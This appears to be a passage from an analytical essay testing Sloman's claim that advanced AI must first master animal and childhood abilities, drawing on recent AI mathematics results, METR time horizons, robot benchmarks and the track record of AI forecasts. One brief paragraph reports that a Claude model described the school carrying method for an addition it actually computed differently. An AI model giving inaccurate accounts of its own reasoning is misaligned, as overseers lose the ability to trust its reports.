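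One of the mathematical results is about shapes, so it is especially relevant to Sloman's claim. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid of points has 180 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart, and 288 if you shrink the grid so that a chess knight's move is one unit long. Erdős conjectured that for large n no arrangement does much better than a well-chosen grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.

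By July a language model had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. The counterexample fits in a tweet. The blog post *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* points out that both results came from general-purpose language models.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, so the work included contributions from a person who had developed through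 a normal childhood, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

None of these systems needed a squirrel's body or balance. The models also seem to be bad at some things Sloman would have expected a geometer to find easy. Pinheiro and colleagues (2025) gave language models past exams from the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics. The two best models scored about 85% on the theory exams, which would have placed them among the top students in the world. But all the models were relatively weak at geometry and at picturing things in space, which fits the trouble leading models had with the BabyVision puzzles. So weak spatial perception does not seem to prevent a model from doing advanced mathematics.

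The best measurements for engineering come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

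These are largely software tasks, and the longest estimates come from tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks. Even so, automatic programming has improved greatly since 2012, when Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello called it "wholly and embarrassingly stalled" in their reply to Schmidhuber.

The music row depends on a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, in which 97% of 9,000 people could not tell AI-generated songs from human ones. The result shows that the songs sound normal, but Sloman asked for more than that.

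He also wanted a detailed analysis of how the machine works, including any differences from people. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another calculated the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. So researchers can explain some small steps, and they know not to rely on the model's own account, but nobody has explained a major proof in this way.

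### Where mathematical intuition comes from

Sloman could reply that the models do mathematics differently from the Greeks, and this may be true. But if so, advanced AI does not need an animal's spatial abilities, at least for mathematics.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* suggests that people don't have a special faculty for mathematics either. In its account, people are good at recognising patterns and bad at logic, so they write symbols down to divide a hard inference into easy steps. With practice, they learn to do some of these steps in their heads. Mathematicians search for proofs by following intuitions that come from experience, and language models have begun to do something similar.

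The post has some evidence for this from an experiment. Its author taught people a little abstract algebra through examples, then asked them about the general rules. Their answers were barely better than guessing. AI systems have also improved with less built-in logic. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reached the silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean for it. The following year, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard.

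Sloman would agree with part of this, since he also thought mathematicians had good intuitions long before they had formal logic. The disagreement is about whether those intuitions come from handling objects or from practice with mathematics, though they could come from both.

The Jacobian conjecture also poses a problem for Sloman because it shows that people's sense of necessity is fallible. Mathematicians published flawed proofs of the conjecture over almost 90 years. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, so anyone who believed they had proved the conjecture for all dimensions had "seen" that something false must be true. However, Sloman's own examples, such as a string in a ring, are much simpler.

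### Learning about the world from other people

The models could also have learned some spatial and causal skills indirectly, from text and images made by people who have handled cups and string for years.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network received only the names of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity with very few errors. When they changed this activity to represent a different position, the network's next moves changed to fit it. So a network can learn a kind of map from symbols alone, which counts against Brooks's comparison with the Korean dictionary. But Othello, with its 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

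Robots provide a more practical test. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model on 12 benchmarks, most of which involved controlling robots. Before each test, the model could study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train specialised robot models, and write notes and code for itself. It matched or beat the best published results on most benchmarks. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 71% of the time without any demonstrations and 91% with them.

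The model did worse when it had to set the angle of every joint than when it only had to choose where the robot's hand should go. One would expect this if it had learned about physical tasks largely from people, who often write about where to put their hands but rarely about the angle of their elbows. However, its training may also have included robot data, in which case the result is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text and images.

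Its knowledge also has gaps. In a more realistic household test without demonstrations, it left a refrigerator open and had trouble working out how unfamiliar mechanisms operate. It often could not tell whether it had succeeded. A toddler with a new toy is better at this sort of exploration.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare the models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people have found out. A market price, for example, reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but the price itself is not intelligent.

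In 2023, Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested one consequence of this view by asking children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults were more likely than the models to choose the teapot. Gopnik attributes this to children being good at finding out something new, while models are good at passing on what people already know.

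The new theorems are a problem for this explanation, because no book contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and printing presses do not prove theorems. The models may still depend on human culture for their concepts and methods, as mathematicians do. The explanation remains more convincing for physical discoveries, which require someone to observe the world.

If the view is right, it helps Sloman less than it might seem to, because only the work that engineers still have to do matters for the argument about forecasts. If language models could never have existed without people who had once been toddlers, animal and childhood competences would be a necessary part of the history of AI, just as they are of the history of the dictionary. But engineers don't have to build those competences again, because the text already exists.

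### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that AI researchers should stop trying to copy how minds work. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that over 70 years of research, general methods that improve with more computation, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly proved the most effective. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Systems built on human knowledge usually did well at first, but their progress slowed and systems that used more computation overtook them.

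This suggests that engineers do not need to understand a squirrel before building something intelligent. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a forum post, makes the related argument that brains consist mostly of general learning machinery rather than many separate modules that evolved for particular tasks. It cites the success of deep learning as indirect evidence.

Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful systems still contain a lot of human design. For example, networks that recognise pictures have usually been built to treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right corner, because engineers knew that position doesn't matter. People also collect the data and choose the task. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving as quickly as before, so researchers could not count on ever cheaper computation.

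Brooks also thinks evolution has given people perhaps a hundred perceptual tricks that they use without noticing. He gives the example of judging from a telephone call whether someone is outdoors or in a large, empty building. A general learner might pick up such tricks from the right data, but somebody would first have to realise that the tricks matter.

Since 2019, language models have mostly supported Sutton's view. Their basic design includes some human ideas, but much of their improvement came from more data and computation. Sutton disagrees. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He also said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

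Sutton, who argues against copying minds in "The Bitter Lesson", agrees with Sloman about squirrels. The essay and Sloman's claim can both be right, because the essay is about how to build a system and Sloman's claim is about what the system must be able to do. An AI might need a squirrel's abilities and get them from a general learning method, without anyone having studied squirrels. The bitter lesson therefore suggests that these abilities are easier to obtain, but it does not show that AI can do without them.

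### Three kinds of advanced AI

Whether the third step holds depends on what people mean by advanced AI.

If advanced AI means AI that can do everything people do, including physical work, it needs many of the abilities of animals and children. Such a system would have to carry a sleeping child upstairs, repair a gutter and build the toy crane, so it needs most of what a toddler can do and much more. It doesn't need every animal ability, since people can't leap between treetops or weave a nest with their mouths. But this conclusion is true mainly by definition, so it doesn't show whether physical competence is a foundation for other abilities.

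The step looks mostly false for AI that does most remote intellectual work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020) estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and none of these jobs requires climbing a ladder. The results in mathematics and software show that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work without an animal's physical abilities, but not that it can do most remote work. Some remote work involves interpreting images or reasoning about space. An insurance assessor looks at photographs of a damaged roof, and an architect has to imagine how people will move through a building. Current models would probably be less reliable at these tasks, given their low scores on pictures and video in the CogGym comparison.

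A defender of the step could point to the words "something equally hard". Language models were hard to build, but they learned to debate, program and prove theorems within fifteen years of Sloman's commentary. If building them counts as equally hard, the step may be true, but it is no longer a reason to expect a long wait.

The step is weakest for AI that speeds up AI research. Much of this research is writing code, running experiments on computers and measuring the results, which is close to what METR tests. In the same 2012 book as Sloman's commentary, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel wrote that a machine smart enough to be a general household servant would not necessarily be able to work in an AI laboratory. It now seems that the reverse is also true, and that machines became able to do the laboratory work before the household work.

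METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and may differ between companies. Neither company's models needed a body to help with research or write code, though people still have to build the data centres.

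## How overlooked difficulty affects forecasts of AI

If human-level AI includes physical work, it needs most of what a toddler can do. A forecaster who overlooks those abilities may expect human-level AI too soon. The size of the error depends on how engineers obtain the abilities the forecaster left out.

### Three abilities missing from the list

Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI requires five abilities, which will take engineers 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years to build. In fact it requires eight, and the three that the forecaster overlooked will take 5, 9 and 16 years.

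If engineers build the competences one after another, the forecaster expects the work to take 40 years, but it actually takes 70. Each competence the forecaster overlooks makes the forecast too early by however long that competence takes to build.

If separate teams build the competences at the same time, the total time depends only on the slowest one. The forecaster expects 12 years, and the true figure is 16. Even this smaller error occurs only because the slowest competence is missing from the forecaster's list. If that competence took 11 years instead of 16, the forecast would be right. If each of the eight is equally likely to be the slowest, the chance that the forecaster left it out is 3/8, or about 38%.

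Now suppose that one general learning method takes 15 years to develop and produces all eight competences. A forecaster who foresees the method correctly predicts 15 years, even if some competences are missing from the list. One who does not foresee it and adds up the times for the five listed competences predicts 40 years, which is 25 years too long. A more observant forecaster who also fails to foresee the method, but notices all eight competences and adds up their times, predicts 70 years, which is 55 years too long.

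| | Forecast from five competences | True time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 40 years | 70 years | 30 years too early |
| All at the same time | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years too early |
| One general method, foreseen | 15 years | 15 years | None |
| One general method, not foreseen | 40 years | 15 years | 25 years too late |

Overlooking a competence therefore distorts a forecast most when that competence is slow to build and the general method does not cover it. If the method produced everything except skilful hands, and those took 30 years by themselves, a forecaster who forgot about hands would predict AI 15 years too early.

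Language models learned to debate, program and prove theorems largely through one general method, so the last two rows best describe the recent history of intellectual work. It is too early to say which rows best describe physical work.

### First steps and single performances

A forecaster with a complete list can still misjudge how far there is to go. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, wrote about the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as the start of a continuous path to human-level AI, so that any improvement seems to bring the goal closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

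In the example above, engineers take four years to build the easiest competence. Someone who sees this might assume that each of the other seven will also take four years, and so expect a total of 32 years instead of 70.

Mitchell's first fallacy is similar. But some first steps do lead to the goal, or at least a long way towards it. The networks that won Schmidhuber's competitions belonged to the same broad family as today's language models, so anyone who dismissed them in 2012 as no real progress towards general intelligence was mistaken.

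Brooks (2017) described the related error of inferring a general competence from a single performance. If a person tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. The image-labelling systems of the time could produce the caption but could not answer such questions about Frisbees. Brooks argued that people are used to judging other people this way and go wrong when they judge machines the same way.

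This is one of seven errors in his essay. The others are:

- overestimating what a technology will do in the short run and underestimating it in the long run
- imagining future AI as a kind of magic, with no limits that anyone could check
- taking words such as "learn" and "understand" in their full human sense when someone applies them to a machine
- assuming that exponential growth will continue
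- picturing a new technology in a world that has otherwise stayed the same
- expecting new technology to spread much faster than factories and households replace their equipment.

Brooks's list of mistakes in AI forecasting does not include failing to notice what animals and children can do, although he has spent much of his career thinking about insects and toddlers. He evidently thought other mistakes could explain most of the excessive optimism.

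His example of exponential growth is the iPod. About $400 bought 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and 160 in 2007, doubling each year. At that rate, an iPod would have had 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the largest iPhone then had 256. The doubling stopped because people could already carry all their music.

Brooks describes real errors, but avoiding them did not make him right about software. He wrote in the same essay that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after a month of lessons. Nine years later, AI systems were completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Image-reading language models can also answer the Frisbee questions. Inferring this competence from the captions was a mistake in 2017, but a forecaster who did so would have been only a few years early.

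### Forecasts that came too early

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late. In 1996, a computer settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s. Neither task requires eyes or hands, so Simon and Newell underestimated the difficulty of thinking itself.

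Simon's broader prediction of 1965, that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, included physical work and was far too optimistic. He made it even though, in a 1960 essay on automation, he had listed the flexible use of the senses and hands, and legs that can cope with rough ground, among people's greatest remaining advantages over machines. Marvin Minsky was also much too optimistic when he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

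The best example for Sloman is a project at MIT in the summer of 1966. Seymour Papert planned for a group of summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. They were to begin with simple objects such as balls and bricks, and the plan for August extended to tools and cups. The program was supposed to separate objects from the background and name them. Reliable recognition of everyday objects took more than forty years longer, and here the reason clearly was perception. (Papert promised only part of a visual system, though, and retellings often make the plan sound sillier than it was.)

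In the 1990s, the engineer Kevin Warwick compared his small wheeled robots at the University of Reading to insects, and expected machines to reach the level of cats and then of people. His forecast is an example of the first-step fallacy, with animals treated as steps toward human intelligence. AI has not progressed in that order, because machines can now do research mathematics while no robot can do everything a cat does.

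Driverless cars are a mixed case. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, the leading American service, operated in five major cities in 2025, but its cars still needed people. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays people about $20 through an app for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

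The stuck cars could detect the lights and steer without trouble, but the situation was unusual and they could not determine with confidence what to do. The car with the open door could not close it because it has no hand, but that physical limitation explains little of the delay.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists several more predictions that came too early. By September, five of the site's eleven forecasts had been decided, and four of those had failed: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 80% failure rate is not typical of forecasters in general. None of the four failed because machines lacked physical skills such as climbing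 or grasping. Reading X-rays depends on perception, but radiologists also do a lot of other work.

### Forecasts that came too late

Recent forecasts about mathematics have gone wrong in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the typical AI expert expected a computer to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The typical superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of forecasting political and economic events, expected it in 2035. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold.

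In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

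| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, AI experts | 2030 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 |
| A famous unsolved mathematical problem, AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |
| 32% on the FrontierMath test, Todd | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

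Todd had put the chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 30% or lower and another quarter at 81% or higher, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

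Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which half of the participants expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are therefore not always too optimistic about near-term progress, though they may be wrong about 2030.

Todd's collection consists mainly of forecasts about test scores and revenue, and includes none about folding shirts or climbing ladders. It therefore shows only that people underestimated AI in the areas where it improved fastest. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

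### Successive surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked people who publish at the leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Answers to this question |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 259 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 461 |
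| 2023 | 2047 | 1,714 |

The forecast date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer in one year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which took place after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers presumably changed their minds about how fast AI was improving, since the abilities of toddlers had not changed.

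The newest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is from December 2024. Its full title ends with "sooner than we thought", so the trend towards earlier dates seems to have continued. The survey is also the source of the 2054 estimate for an unsolved mathematical problem, which was 28 years too late even though the researchers had moved their dates earlier.

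Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. The date for occupations was 2164 in the previous year's survey. Because similar experts gave such different answers to nearly the same question, neither date deserves much confidence.

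The surveys may also attract optimists, because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to work in it.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that one of the best-known annual reports on AI predicted "AGI 2027" without defining artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the spring of 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defined it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The panel's median forecast for such AI was 2050, later than the 2047 of the 2023 survey, even though the panel's definition left out physical work. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison is rough, but concern about robots cannot be the main reason for the panel's caution.

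*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast for the first general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. To qualify, the system must be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, a task very similar to Sloman's toy crane example. The forecast moved 22 years earlier even though the written criteria included this difficult physical task.

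The current forecasts with the earliest dates do not cover physical skills. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Overlooking the difficulty of animals' physical skills would therefore not make this forecast wrong.

### Brooks's dated predictions

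Few critics of AI forecasts have made dated predictions of their own, but Brooks published a long list on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade it every year until 2050. Many of his predictions are about animals and children. His latest yearly scorecard is from January 2026, and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* updated it in the middle of that year.

| Prediction | Date | Position in 2026 |
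|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that remembers long-term context | Demonstration from 2023, in use in 2025 | Partly met |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Demonstration no earlier than 2025 | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Not yet |
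| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with the ongoing existence of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

The first prediction was correct, but only on a generous reading. Brooks admits that he had no idea the big thing would be language models, and these are a form of deep learning rather than something beyond it. He grades his prediction about the conversational agent as wrong because language models have no lasting memory of their own. This may be too strict, since chatbots can store notes on earlier conversations, which is at least a simple version of the extra mechanism he asks for.

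The robot predictions are harder to grade because most of them say "no earlier than", so they come true if nothing happens. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 3000" beside every entry would have a perfect score so far but would have provided no useful information. Brooks's dates were more useful because in 2018 many people were promising these things much sooner. He had also hoped that some of them would arrive close to the earliest date, and he acknowledges that he was too optimistic about this.

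In the 2026 update he also marked two robot predictions for 2028 as correct 18 months early, because he saw no real progress towards them. He is probably right, but scores on some robot benchmarks rose sharply in autumn 2026, after his update, so waiting would have been safer.

Brooks's entries on animals and children will be hard to judge even when their dates arrive. A robot only has to *seem* as faithful as a dog, and some owners may feel that way about a machine long before 2048. Brooks does not describe a test for understanding people as a six-year-old does. He writes that the dog is "so much harder than most people imagine it to be", which is Sloman's complaint applied to forecasts.

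Brooks explains the delivery robot in the same way. A nine-year-old can climb out of a van, go up an unfamiliar staircase to a dark porch and work out how to open a kind of parcel bin she has never seen. By the age of four, children can open and close doors with unfamiliar handles. Brooks wrote that he had seen nothing remotely like the delivery task in a robot demonstration.

In a newer and riskier prediction, Brooks expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He will be wrong if robots are fitting small nuts and bolts in ordinary workshops by then.

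Paying attention to what children can do seems to have helped Brooks with robots so far, but it did not help him foresee what language models would do.

### Does failing to notice cause optimism?

The historical record is not enough to answer this question, because people who made early forecasts differed from other people in many ways. To support Sloman, an experiment would have to show that forecasters give later and more accurate dates after being reminded of abilities they had overlooked. Later dates alone would not be enough, because a reminder could make forecasters gloomier without correcting a mistake.

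There is good evidence for the first part in everyday planning. In 2004 the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how long they would need for tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document or preparing food. Participants who first broke the task into its parts gave longer and less biased estimates. The same could well happen with AI, although forecasters can't draw on experience of building human-level AI as people can with shopping.

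The two questions in the AI Impacts surveys come close to such an experiment. Researchers asked about occupations first considered several particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all occupations. Researchers asked about tasks did not do this. Thinking about difficult jobs may be one reason the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. But the wording of the questions also differed, and the difficult jobs did not have to be physical. Nobody can yet tell which date is more accurate.

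A simpler approach is to compare forecasters by what they know. If Sloman was right, people who study animals or children should give later dates than other experts with the same knowledge of AI. The AI Impacts surveys cannot test this because they sample people who publish at AI conferences. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, in which the overall median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050. The median was 2040 among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The difference is in the direction Sloman would expect, but it is small, and philosophers of AI are not experts on animal cognition.

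People who have studied human cognition differ in their forecasts of AI. Gary Marcus, who tested whether babies learn abstract rules, is among the best-known sceptics about current AI. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but it proved correct. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on memory and imagination in the human brain, and in 2025 he expected human-level AI within about five to ten years.

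### When specialists overrate their own subject

If researchers who study children did give later dates, they might know about difficulties that others overlook. They might also overestimate the difficulty, because people who have spent decades on a problem tend to see every complication in it.

AI researchers may have misjudged how hard their own work is to automate. In the 2016 survey, they expected machines to take over AI research several decades after surgery. Ten years later, AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and help with much of the research, while surgeons still perform operations themselves.

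The public may have a similar tendency. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. This is perhaps because people know all the small tasks in their own job but know a scientist's job mainly from the results. The two answers are still consistent, since an AI system could make a great discovery in chemistry without being able to do practical work such as unblocking a sink.

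Brooks is a counterexample. He has worked in AI and robotics for fifty years, and by his own account he was too optimistic about robots.

Researchers could test whether experts know how hard their subject is for AI or exaggerate its difficulty. They could ask child psychologists, roboticists and mathematicians to predict AI scores within the next year or two, both on tasks for toddlers and on mathematical problems. If the psychologists were the most accurate on the toddler tasks, they would know something that the others had missed. If their predictions for those tasks were consistently too low, but they predicted the mathematics scores as well as anyone, they would be overrating the difficulty of what they study.
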